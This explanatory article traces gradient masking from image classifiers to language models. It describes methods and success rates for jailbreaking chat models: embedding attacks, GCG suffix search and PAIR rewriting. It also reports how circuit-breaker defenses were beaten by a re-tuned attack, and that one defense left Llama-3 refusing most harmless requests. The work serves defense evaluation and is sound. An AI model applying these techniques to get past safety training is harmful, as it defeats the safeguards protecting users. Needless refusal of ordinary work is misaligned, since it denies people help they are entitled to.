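# Gradient masking in text models and its weaker effect on discrete attacks

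## What is gradient masking?

Gradient masking occurs when a machine-learning model has adversarial examples but its gradients do not help an attacker find them. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within stated limits, so that the model gets it wrong. For example, adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a stop sign may make the model label it a yield sign. Masking matters most to people who test defenses, because a masked model scores well against attacks that rely on gradients, while an attacker with another method still finds inputs that fool it. Researchers worked most of this out on image classifiers between 2014 and 2018, and their terms carried over to text models.

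### Classifiers, logits and the gradient

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this by computing one raw score per class, the logit, and turning the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. In the form given in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the probability of class $i$ is

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

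where $z_i$ is the logit and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. The temperature divides the logits and so makes the probabilities more or less extreme. Take three classes with logits 4, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At temperature 10 they flatten to 40.2%, 32.9% and 26.9%, and at temperature 0.1 the top class takes all but about two billionths. The winning class is the same each time.

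The loss measures how wrong an answer is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class, so it is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes with each number that feeds into it. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's parameters to adjust them and lower the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the input, using the gradient with respect to that input.

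### Attacks that follow the gradient

The simplest such attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computed

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct class, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss. Every pixel moves up or down by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. Their explanation of why this works starts from a linear model. If the image has $n$ pixels and the model's weights have average size $m$, the pixel changes together shift the output by $\varepsilon m n$. The limit on each pixel stays fixed while the total effect grows with the number of pixels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a step of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of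 99.9%, and a deeper network one of 89.4%.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took many smaller steps instead, a method known as projected gradient descent:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed changes, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the image to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the set. If no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, $\Pi$ clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The team ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points per image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They concluded that projected gradient descent is about as strong as an attack can be if it uses only gradients, but conceded that there might be isolated inputs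 with much higher loss that the attack would not find.

Researchers report accuracy under attack, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly after an attack has tried to change its answer. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on the examples their attack produced, a defense called adversarial training. The network reached 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes.

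### When a failed attack proves little

A high accuracy under attack has two possible explanations. Either few adversarial examples exist within the limits, or they exist and the attack missed them. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the difference into a formula. Let $L(\theta)$ now stand for the true adversarial risk, the average over all inputs of the worst loss that any allowed change can cause. Let $\hat{L}(\theta, f)$ be the average loss on the inputs that a particular attack $f$ returns. Then

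$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

An attack can only return allowed inputs, so the measured risk never exceeds the true risk, and a weak attack can make a model look safer than it is. The true risk is impractical to compute for a large network, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on how much a weaker one underestimated it. Uesato and colleagues built an attack that needs no gradient from the model. It estimates the slope from differences between the model's outputs at pairs of nearby points. With stronger attacks, they cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defense that cleans up an image before classifying it, from 75% to below 10%.

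Gradient masking hides a model's weaknesses from attacks that follow the gradient. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) used the term for defenses that construct a model without useful gradients. Its example is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest stored example. This classifier has no gradient to follow, but it still has adversarial examples.

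### Transfer from a substitute model

Whether hiding the gradient protects a model depends on what else the attacker can use. An attacker with white-box access sees the whole model, one with score access sees only its output scores, and one with label-only access sees only its final answer. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, groups the last two as black-box attacks, in which the attacker queries the model and receives labels or confidences.

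Papernot and colleagues could see only the labels that the target model returned. They sent it a modest number of images, trained a substitute model on the returned labels, and computed adversarial examples on the substitute, whose gradients they could see. The target also misclassified many of these examples, because the two models have similar boundaries between classes. A digit classifier hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%, respectively, after only 800 queries each.

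The same paper shows the effect on masking with a digit classifier trained on adversarial examples with a small step of 0.15, then attacked with a step of 0.3. The sign attack computed on the classifier itself succeeded 10.12% of the time, while examples transferred from a substitute model succeeded 38.54% of the time. Training with the larger step of 0.3 cut these rates to 0.91% and 1.31%. The small-step training had mostly made the gradient near the inputs less useful to an attacker, while the large-step training had removed many of the adversarial examples that these attacks could find. Defensive distillation, the high-temperature training method of *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), also stopped the direct attack but not the transferred one.

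Transfer attacks need a substitute model. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that building a substitute for a very large model takes enormous amounts of data and computing, and that only a handful of companies could have imitated GPT-3 in this way.

### Masking that nobody designed

A network can develop gradient masking during training. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, studied an image classifier trained against single-step attacks. Such training can produce either a model that resists the attack's changes to the image or a model on which the attack computes ineffective changes, and here it produced the second. The classifier's loss curved so sharply around each image that the gradient gave the attack a poor direction. A single-step attack computed on the classifier itself produced an error rate of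 26.6%, compared with 36.3% for examples transferred from an undefended network. The classifier's gradients were also larger on average than those of the ordinary version, 0.17 compared with 0.10, so masking does not require small gradients.

Rounding can have the same effect without any defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in models that read marked ballots. The models were often so confident that their probabilities were rounded to exactly 1 and 0, which left no slope for an attack to follow. A different loss function avoided the problem.

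### Obfuscated gradients

Other defenses cause gradient masking through their design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls this type of masking "obfuscated gradients" and distinguishes three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defense includes a step that has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. For instance, thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-level scale, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a tiny change to the pixel usually leaves this encoding the same. Attackers get around this by running the real defense forward, then replacing the broken step with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient. On CIFAR-10, this method reduced the accuracy under attack of a model defended with thermometer encoding from 50% to 0%.

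Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defense, such as resizing and padding each image at random before classification. A gradient computed for one random draw is unreliable for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. This reduced the resizing defense's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defense passes the input through a long loop of computation, which makes the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Attackers can instead write the input as the output of a differentiable function, chosen so that the loop leaves its outputs unchanged, and search over that function's inputs. PixelDefend is one such defense, but Athalye and colleagues found the smooth approximation sufficient against it and reduced its accuracy to 9%. Uesato and colleagues found a similar result using a different method.

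"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined the nine defenses at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness under white-box access without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two held up to their claims. Both used adversarial training, and the version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

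### The problem in 2024 and after

These results were well known when *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a new image defense. The defense gives the network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, takes a prediction from each of several layers, and combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which keeps one overconfident layer from deciding the result. Without adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on the harder CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. There also seemed to be good evidence against masking, because following the model's gradient produced pictures that people could recognize as the target class, which suggested that the gradient carried real information.

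In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained the defense from its published code and plotted the loss around an image. The surface was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when the team switched off the defense's randomness. They then used existing techniques to build an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defense.

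| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| … transferred from a copy with plain averaging in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| … with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| … with more steps, more averaging and another loss function | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Of the three refinements to projected gradient descent, computing the attack on a copy of the defense without CrossMax lowered accuracy the most, by 21.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Examples computed on that copy fooled the full defense better than examples computed on the defense directly, so CrossMax had been hiding the gradient more than it had been stopping the attack. The figures come from 100 test images and were corrected after Fort found a bug in the first version of the re-evaluation that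 allowed changes ten times larger than the limit.

Some defenses withstand adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defenses that compress and rebuild an image before classification. One of them, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used gradients computed through the defense but failed against attacks that avoided those gradients, which is the usual pattern of masking. Another, a version of the CRDR model that rebuilds images more realistically, lost only a little accuracy. Attacks using its true gradient were the strongest or close to the strongest, except when the largest image changes were allowed, where a substitute gradient sometimes worked better.

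### From pixels to tokens

All of these attacks change pixel values in small real-valued steps, which makes them continuous attacks. Images suit continuous attacks because, as NIST notes, gradient methods apply to them directly. Text cannot be changed in such small steps, because a language model reads it as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers that it uses in its computations. An attacker with white-box access can follow the gradient with respect to an embedding, but the result will rarely be the embedding of any token.

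A discrete attack must produce actual text, so it changes whole characters, words or tokens. Substitution search, for example, tries replacements, runs the model on them and keeps those that help the attack. It needs the model's outputs but not its gradient.

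## What does gradient masking mean when the input is made of tokens?

A language model has a usable gradient at its embeddings but none at its tokens, so an attack on text can fail even when nothing hides the gradient. Gradient masking is therefore only one possible explanation for a failed attack on a text model, and there are more alternatives to consider than with an image classifier.

### Where the gradient stops

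A model's embeddings form a table $W$ with one row per token. For token number $k$, the model passes row $k$, the embedding $e = W_k$, to its first layer. Everything after the lookup is arithmetic and smooth functions, so the loss has a derivative with respect to each number in $e$. It has no derivative with respect to $k$, because the token numbering is arbitrary and nothing lies between token 412 and token 413, so $k$ can't change by a small amount.

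The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) points out that attackers also lack a clear way to measure the distance between two sentences, whereas the distance between two images is easy to compute. Attackers can still use the gradient at the embeddings. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) describes gradient methods as solving a relaxed problem, meaning an easier version without the constraint that the answer must be text.

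Restoring that constraint afterwards is difficult. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the current token sat at (0, 0), and the nearest other tokens sat at (2, 0) and (0, −2). If the loss rises fastest toward the upper right, a small step leads to (0.1, 0.1). No token has that embedding, and the nearest one is still (0, 0), so rounding to the nearest token undoes the step. To land closer to (2, 0), the attacker must move past (1, 1), where the gradient measured at the start may no longer hold. Rounding to (2, 0) also discards the upward half of the move. Trying every text is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens.

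### Attacks on the embeddings

An attacker who runs the model on their own computer can change its embeddings directly, without converting them back to text. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) did this to Llama-2-7B-chat in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, to make it comply with requests its developers had trained it to refuse. The attack aimed to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, since a model that begins this way tends to continue. It took sign steps like those used on images, but with no limit on how far an embedding could move, and the resulting embeddings did not correspond to any words. It succeeded on every request in a standard test set after an average of 8.8 steps, several orders of magnitude faster than the text attacks of the time.

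Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) repeated this on four open models in *Soft Prompt Threats*. When they checked the model's replies several times during each attack and counted the attack as successful if any check found a success, the success rate was 100% for every model and setting except one, where it was 99.4%.

These attacks need white-box access. A hosted model accepts only text, and embeddings found on one model do not work on another, because each model has its own embedding table. The attacks are still useful for testing a defense, because they show how well the gradient works when the attacker does not have to produce text.

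### Three explanations for the same result

Let $X$ be the set of texts an attacker may use, $E(x')$ the embeddings of a text $x'$, and $L(e)$ the loss when the model receives embeddings $e$. Let $R$ be the region of embeddings that a continuous attack may search. If $R$ contains the embeddings of every text in $X$, then

$$\max_{x' \in X} L(E(x')) \;\le\; \max_{e \in R} L(e)$$

The left side is the most damage a discrete attack could do, and the right side is the most a continuous attack could do. Three obstacles can keep an attacker from doing that much damage or make a model look safer than it is.

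- **Masking:** The gradient at the embeddings is uninformative. An attack that follows it stays far below the right side, although damaging inputs exist.
- **Hard search:** The gradient is sound and leads to damaging embeddings, but they match no text. Damaging texts may exist too, but they are hard to find among so many combinations.
- **Missing coverage:** The defenders trained the model to withstand changes within some region $R$, but the attacker uses texts whose embeddings lie outside it. The inequality then gives no protection, however well the training worked.

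Each of them produces a table of results in which a model withstands one attack and falls to another.

| Explanation | Attacks that tend to fail | Attacks that tend to work |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Those that follow the gradient | Those that do without it |
| Hard search | Automated attacks on text | Attacks on embeddings, and people writing their own prompts |
| Missing coverage | The kind used in training | Other kinds |

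Masking and missing coverage are especially easy to confuse because both can make attacks that follow the gradient fail while attacks that reword the text succeed. Missing coverage can have this effect when a developer trains a model only against small changes to embeddings.

The claim that masking protects text models less is about how much protection masking adds, so it is compatible with text being hard to attack. Suppose masking cut the success rate of a continuous attack from 95% to 10%, a drop of 85 percentage points, and that of a substitution search from 60% to 55%, a drop of 5. Masking would have added far less protection against the substitution search, even though that search was the weaker attack on the unmasked model.

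### Text is hard to search even with a good gradient

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that attacks on language models are harder to automate than attacks on image classifiers. Their reasons do not depend on gradient masking. Someone attacking an image classifier can increase an exact loss, but "harmful output" from a language model has no exact loss function, so attackers substitute a measurable goal, such as getting the model to begin its reply with an agreeable sentence. The set of possible texts is also discrete and practically unlimited. Rando and colleagues call discrete optimization "extremely inefficient and close to random search" and note that people still find better attacks than automated methods do.

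On Llama-2-7B-chat, for example, an attack that followed the gradient to change the input embeddings made the model agree to every request within a few steps, so the gradient was informative. The best-known text attack that uses gradients, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses them to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model on those tokens. It succeeded on only 56% of requests, according to the figures that Schwinn and colleagues cite in the 2024 paper. The two results use different measures of success, so the gap is only a rough guide to how hard it is to search over tokens. That difficulty may not explain the whole gap, because the embeddings could move without limit and, for some requests, no short text may have the same effect. The difficulty also depends on the model, as GCG reached 99% on Vicuna-7B.

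### Noisy gradients in diffusion language models

The clearest candidate for masking in a current text model comes from diffusion language models. Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills them in over many steps, using the text on both sides of each blank. (The literature calls the blanks "masks", but they have nothing to do with gradient masking.)

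During training, the model sees answers with a random share $t$ of their tokens blanked out and learns to restore them. Its loss is therefore an average over random choices. For a question $x$, a correct answer $y$ and a string $s$ added after the question, the loss that an attacker wants to raise is

$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}_{t,m}\Big[-\sum_{i\,\in\,m} \log p\big(y_i \mid y_{\text{visible}},\, x,\, s\big)\Big]$$

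where $m$ is the set of blanked positions. Nobody can compute this average exactly for answers of normal length, so an attacker has to sample.

In *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) compared two diffusion models with left-to-right models of similar size. They attacked each model with a version of GCG that added 4 or 8 tokens to general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA benchmark and tried to make the answers wrong. They used 50 questions, 50 attack steps and 64 candidate tokens at each position. Each gradient for a diffusion model came from a single random choice of $t$ and $m$.

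| Model | How it writes | Largest fall in accuracy | Average gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | −0.02 | 2,100 |
| Llama-3-8B | Left to right | 0.44 | 427 |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 0.05 | 1,472 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Left to right | 0.25 | 1,627 |

The attack slightly improved LLaDA's accuracy. LLaDA's gradients were about five times as large as Llama-3's, so vanishing gradients cannot be the reason. During the attack, the loss of the left-to-right models climbed steadily, while the loss of the diffusion models swung up and down. Yadav and colleagues explain that the direction of the gradient changes greatly depending on which tokens are blank, so a step that helps the attack for one choice of blanks may hurt it for the next. They see the resistance as a by-product of how diffusion models train. In the terms used for image models, this would be gradient masking but not obfuscated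 gradients, since nobody designed it as a defense.

The paper does not use the term "gradient masking". The term also requires that adversarial examples exist, and there is some evidence that they do. The same experiments tested ordinary noise, such as typing errors and shuffled words, which needs no gradient. Averaged over 32 kinds and amounts of noise, LLaDA's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 18.5% to 12.8% and Dream's from 22.0% to 14.4%. Random errors thus harmed LLaDA more than a deliberate attack did. The comparison is imperfect because the noise could alter the whole prompt, while the attack could only add a few tokens at the end.

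Those low starting accuracies are also a weakness of the experiment. Yadav and colleagues looked for the shortest addition that lowered accuracy by at least 20%. If that means 20 percentage points, a model that answers 18.5% of questions correctly could not reach the threshold even by getting every question wrong. Llama-3 started at 54.5%, so its accuracy could drop by that much.

Yadav and colleagues claim resistance only to short suffix attacks that use gradients, and say this is not broad adversarial robustness. They did not test longer additions, larger search budgets or attacks designed for diffusion models. One such attack, which they cite, gets diffusion models to comply with harmful requests almost every time.

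An obvious next test would be to average the gradient over many random choices, which is how Athalye and colleagues defeated randomized image defenses. Averaging $n$ independent samples keeps the expected direction and divides the variance by $n$, so 64 samples would reduce the typical error to an eighth. In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the variance of LLaDA's loss estimate shrinks at this rate, and that drawing a new $t$ for every sample is best when the number of samples is fixed. They wanted to train the model more reliably, but an attacker could use the same result. In *DIVA*, Song, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied related diffusion models that also read images, and found that image changes computed from gradients averaged over four samples worked better than random noise.

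Averaging may not be enough for text, however. In *GCG ATTACK ON A DIFFUSION LLM*, Neyroud and Corley (2026) ran a smaller experiment on LLaDA and also saw the loss jump between consecutive edits, in one case from 24.6 to 117.5 and back to 27.2. Of ten edits in that example, the only one that worked had the third-worst loss. Using fewer samples to estimate the loss did not make it jump more, which suggests that sampling noise was not the whole problem. The loss may be a poor predictor of what the model will write, which would mislead a substitution search that ranks candidates by loss, even one that uses no gradient. A search that checks the model's actual replies would be less affected, and Neyroud and Corley found working edits this way that the loss had ranked too low.

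### A badly tuned attack on circuit breakers

An attack can also fail because its operator set it up poorly, even when the gradient is sound and the attack doesn't need to produce text. This happened in the first evaluation of circuit breakers, a defense Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024 that trains a model to disrupt its own internal representations when it starts to produce harmful output. In that evaluation, an attack that could change the embeddings by any amount had reported success rates of just 15.7% on a Mistral model and 9.6% on a Llama-3 model.

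In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) found these figures suspicious because in other fields an unlimited continuous attack should always succeed. They changed the attack by replacing ordinary gradient steps with sign steps, starting from meaningful text instead of a repeated filler token, and collecting 20 replies over the course of each attack instead of judging one.

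| Attack on the embeddings | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Sign steps and new starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| … with 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

The new attack's success does not prove that the defense masked its gradients. The attack still followed the defended model's gradient. A sign step keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient, so it would not have helped if the gradient's direction had been uninformative. The original attack was very sensitive to its step size, and ordinary steps also become too short wherever the gradient is small.

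The same problems occur without any defense. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues found that an attack on the ordinary Llama-2 model needed about ten times as many iterations without the sign step. In their 2024 experiments, collecting several replies raised success on Llama-2 from 68.5% to 100%. Part of the final increase in success against circuit breakers also comes from counting an attack as successful if at least one of 20 replies is harmful.

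Circuit breakers might still have shrunk the gradients, making the original attack less effective than on an ordinary model. That would be a mild form of masking, which a different step size removes. Comparing each model's gradients before and after the defensive training would show whether this happened.

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) counts this result among those that set the standard for testing new defenses that work on a model's internal representations. Schwinn and Geisler recommend embedding attacks as a sanity check. They consider these attacks an unrealistically strong threat to models that accept only text, but think a defense with high reported robustness against them deserves suspicion.

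### Training that covers only one kind of change

Adversarial training on text is slow because each training example requires a discrete attack. Many developers therefore train on continuous changes to the embeddings, which take much less computation. For a harmful request $x$, continuous adversarial training covers all embeddings within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. A paraphrase of the request uses different tokens, and often a different number of them, so it can lie well outside this region.

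*MIXAT* (2025) introduced a training method that places the continuous changes around paraphrases as well:

$$\mathcal{N}(x) = \{\, x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of $x$, and adding $\delta$ means moving the embeddings of $x'$ by $\delta$. Half of the training batches use these combined changes, and the other half apply continuous changes to the original request. The experiments compared this mixed training with continuous-only and paraphrase-only training. The table gives the share of 40 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded. In the PAIR attack, another language model rewrites the request over several rounds. The last column for each model counts a request if any of seven attacks succeeded, including making the request directly.

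| Training | Zephyr-7B: PAIR | Zephyr-7B: GCG | Zephyr-7B: any attack | Llama-3-8B: PAIR | Llama-3-8B: GCG | Llama-3-8B: any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Continuous only | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 70.0% | 7.5% | 82.5% |
| Paraphrases only | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 22.5% | 52.5% | 70.0% |
| Mixed | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 25.0% |

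The Llama-3 results make sense if training mainly protects a model against changes like those it has seen. Continuous-only training cut the success rate of GCG, which uses the gradient, from 47.5% to 7.5%, but left the success rate of PAIR, which does not use the gradient, unchanged. Masking could also explain that result, but it could not explain why paraphrase-only training lowered PAIR's success rate to 22.5% without lowering GCG's. Mixed training lowered both.

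Coverage does not fully explain these results. Continuous training helped against GCG even though GCG adds tokens to the request, which also puts its texts outside the region that the training covers. The robustness may have spread to nearby kinds of change, or the training may have made the gradient less useful to GCG, and success rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The models given mixed training were also more cautious in general. Llama-3 complied with 98% of harmless requests before the training and 40% afterwards, so some of its robustness came from refusing more requests of every kind. With 40 test requests, each one counts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences mean little. The paper's abstract gives an any-attack rate below 20% for mixed training, which holds for Zephyr but not for Llama-3.

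How the two were mixed also mattered. A variant that trained on paraphrases and continuous changes separately, rather than applying one on top of the other, left any-attack rates of 22.5% on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama-3. Adding some GCG examples to the mixed training cut GCG's success rate to 2.5% on both models and the any-attack rates to 7.5% and 15%. But training then took about eight times as long, and developers had turned to continuous changes to avoid such long training times.

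## Why does a substitution search need less from the gradient?

A substitution search uses the gradient, if at all, to decide which replacements to try. It then uses the model's output to decide which ones to keep. A continuous attack follows the gradient, so a bad gradient sends it in the wrong direction. If a substitution search tests its candidates, a bad gradient usually just means that it has to run the model more times.

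### Four ways to use the gradient

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding $e_i$ of the token at position $i$. A continuous attack changes $e_i$ to $e_i + \alpha g_i$, or to $e_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$ if it uses sign steps, where $\alpha$ is the step size.

An attacker can instead use the gradient to score replacements. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, did this for classifiers that read text character by character. They wrote each character as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 marking which character it is. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the loss changes by approximately

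$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

The formula works for tokens too. Looking up an embedding is the same as multiplying the one-hot vector by the embedding table $W$, so the chain rule turns the formula into

$$\mathrm{score}(i, a \to b) = (W_b - W_a)\cdot g_i$$

which is the dot product of the gradient with the change in embedding. Take again a token at (0, 0) whose nearest neighbors sit at (2, 0) and (0, −2), and let the gradient be (0.3, 0.3). The two replacements score 0.6 and −0.6, so HotFlip picks the token at (2, 0). A small gradient step from the same place would round back to the original token.

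One forward and one backward pass estimate the score of every possible swap. Without this approximation, the attacker would have to run the model once for each swap (*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, 2021). To change several characters, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising partly changed texts at each step and extends them. Making 20 changes to a 200-character text, with an alphabet of 70 characters and a beam of 10, takes about 200 forward and backward passes, compared with 2.8 million runs to test every swap.

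HotFlip's beam search ranks texts by their estimated gains, so it uses the gradient both to find candidates and to choose among them. GCG uses the gradient estimate only to make a shortlist, then chooses from it by the actual loss. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) applies GCG to search for the prompt that generated an image.

An attacker can also use the gradient just to choose which word to change, and pick the replacement another way. A word's importance is usually measured by the length of its gradient, $\lVert g_i \rVert_2$. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, note that this ignores direction and so cannot predict what a particular replacement will do. An attacker can also measure importance without a gradient, by deleting each word in turn and recording how much the output changes. According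 to the same survey, ranking words by either measure leads to similar attack performance, but using the gradient takes less computation.

Finally, an attacker can do without the gradient entirely. The greedy search in *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) tries every allowed replacement at every position, uses the model to score each resulting text and keeps the one with the best score. It repeats this until the model gives a wrong answer or no allowed replacements remain.

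### What a bad gradient costs

The table compares these uses under four kinds of damage to the gradient. "Shrunk" means that a defense multiplies all gradients by the same small positive number.

| Use of the gradient | Shrunk | Zero | Noisy | Pointing the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add it to the input | Plain steps become too short; sign steps stay the same | The attack stays where it is | Errors build up over many steps | The attack lowers the loss |
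| Rank swaps (HotFlip) | Same ranking | All swaps tie | Good swaps fall in the ranking | Harmful swaps rank low |
| Order words by importance | Same order | All words tie | The attack changes more words than it needs to | An exact reversal has no effect; large gradients on unimportant words waste changes |
| Do not use it | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Here a "harmful" swap is one that harms the model's accuracy, which is what the attacker wants.

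Shrinking every gradient by the same factor does not change the rankings computed from them. If a defense multiplies every gradient by one millionth, the scores in the example become 0.0000006 and −0.0000006, and HotFlip still picks the same token. The ranking of words by gradient length also stays the same.

Sign steps, which most standard image attacks use, are just as immune to shrinking the gradient, so shrinking cannot explain why masking would protect text models less. If a defense multiplies each number in the gradient by a different positive factor, the HotFlip ranking may change, but every sign stays the same.

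This immunity ends when the gradient's entries become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this with a CIFAR-10 classifier whose logits were very large. They ran 100 sign steps on each of 1,000 images, but almost every entry in the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the classifier's predictions, restored the gradient and made the attack a much more accurate measure of the model's robustness.

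A continuous attack cannot move when the gradient is exactly zero. A search that uses the gradient to shortlist candidates becomes slower but can continue, because it can still choose candidates at random and test them. Suppose 2% of all swaps help the attack, and a good gradient would raise that share to 4% on the shortlist. If the attacker tests 64 candidates, the chance of finding at least one that helps is 93% with the gradient and 73% without it.

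*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) provides a direct comparison for noisy gradients. To save computing time, it replaces the true gradient with an estimate from a simple linear formula. It tests this on attacks that try to make chat models comply with harmful requests. The table gives success rates for a ten-step continuous attack on the embeddings and for GCG, which swaps tokens.

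| Model | Embeddings: true gradient | Embeddings: estimate | Token swaps: true gradient | Token swaps: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.6% | 3.9% | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1% | 18.7% | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 49.3% | 15.4% | 17.2% | 19.4% |

The gradient estimate made the continuous attack much less effective but had no clear effect on the token-swap attack. The token-swap attack used the estimate only to select candidates, then used the true loss to choose which one to keep. The continuous attack had no such check, and Ciosek and colleagues suspect that the estimate's errors compounded from step to step. The estimate did less damage when the continuous attack took only one step.

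The comparison has two weaknesses. Each attack had its own estimator, and the one for token swaps may have been more accurate because it was trained on texts from earlier searches of the same kind. The experiment also didn't include a version of the search that tested randomly chosen candidates. It therefore doesn't show whether the token attack did well because the estimate was good enough or because the attack hardly needed a gradient.

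A gradient that points the wrong way can be worse than none, because it fills the shortlist with swaps that don't help. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, built text classifiers with misleading gradients. They trained a second network to give nearly the same output for every text while having large gradients on unimportant words, then added its output to the original classifier's. This is possible because a function can be almost constant and still be steep. For example, $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ never moves more than 0.001 from zero, but its slope reaches 10.

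The combined classifier gave the same answer as the original on 99% of examples in a sentiment task and 98% in a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The team then attacked it with a version of HotFlip that starts with the word that has the largest gradient. When the misleading gradient pointed to the first word of each text, the attack usually wasted one change there before moving on. In the sentiment task, the attack needed one change for 31.7% of examples on the original classifier and two changes for 31.4% on the combined one.

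Pointing the gradient at common words such as "the" and "of" worked better, because the attack tried to replace all of them before it reached the words that mattered. Wang and colleagues expect methods that do not use gradients to be unaffected. They were writing about methods for explaining a model's answers, but the same reasoning applies to a gradient-free substitution search, because it relies on the model's outputs, which have hardly changed.

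### Crossing a flat region

A gradient describes how the loss changes right next to the current input. A swap moves the embedding a fixed distance, which may be large. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* points out that even synonyms can have embeddings that are far apart, which makes the HotFlip estimate unreliable. However, a large move can also carry the input across a region where the loss is flat.

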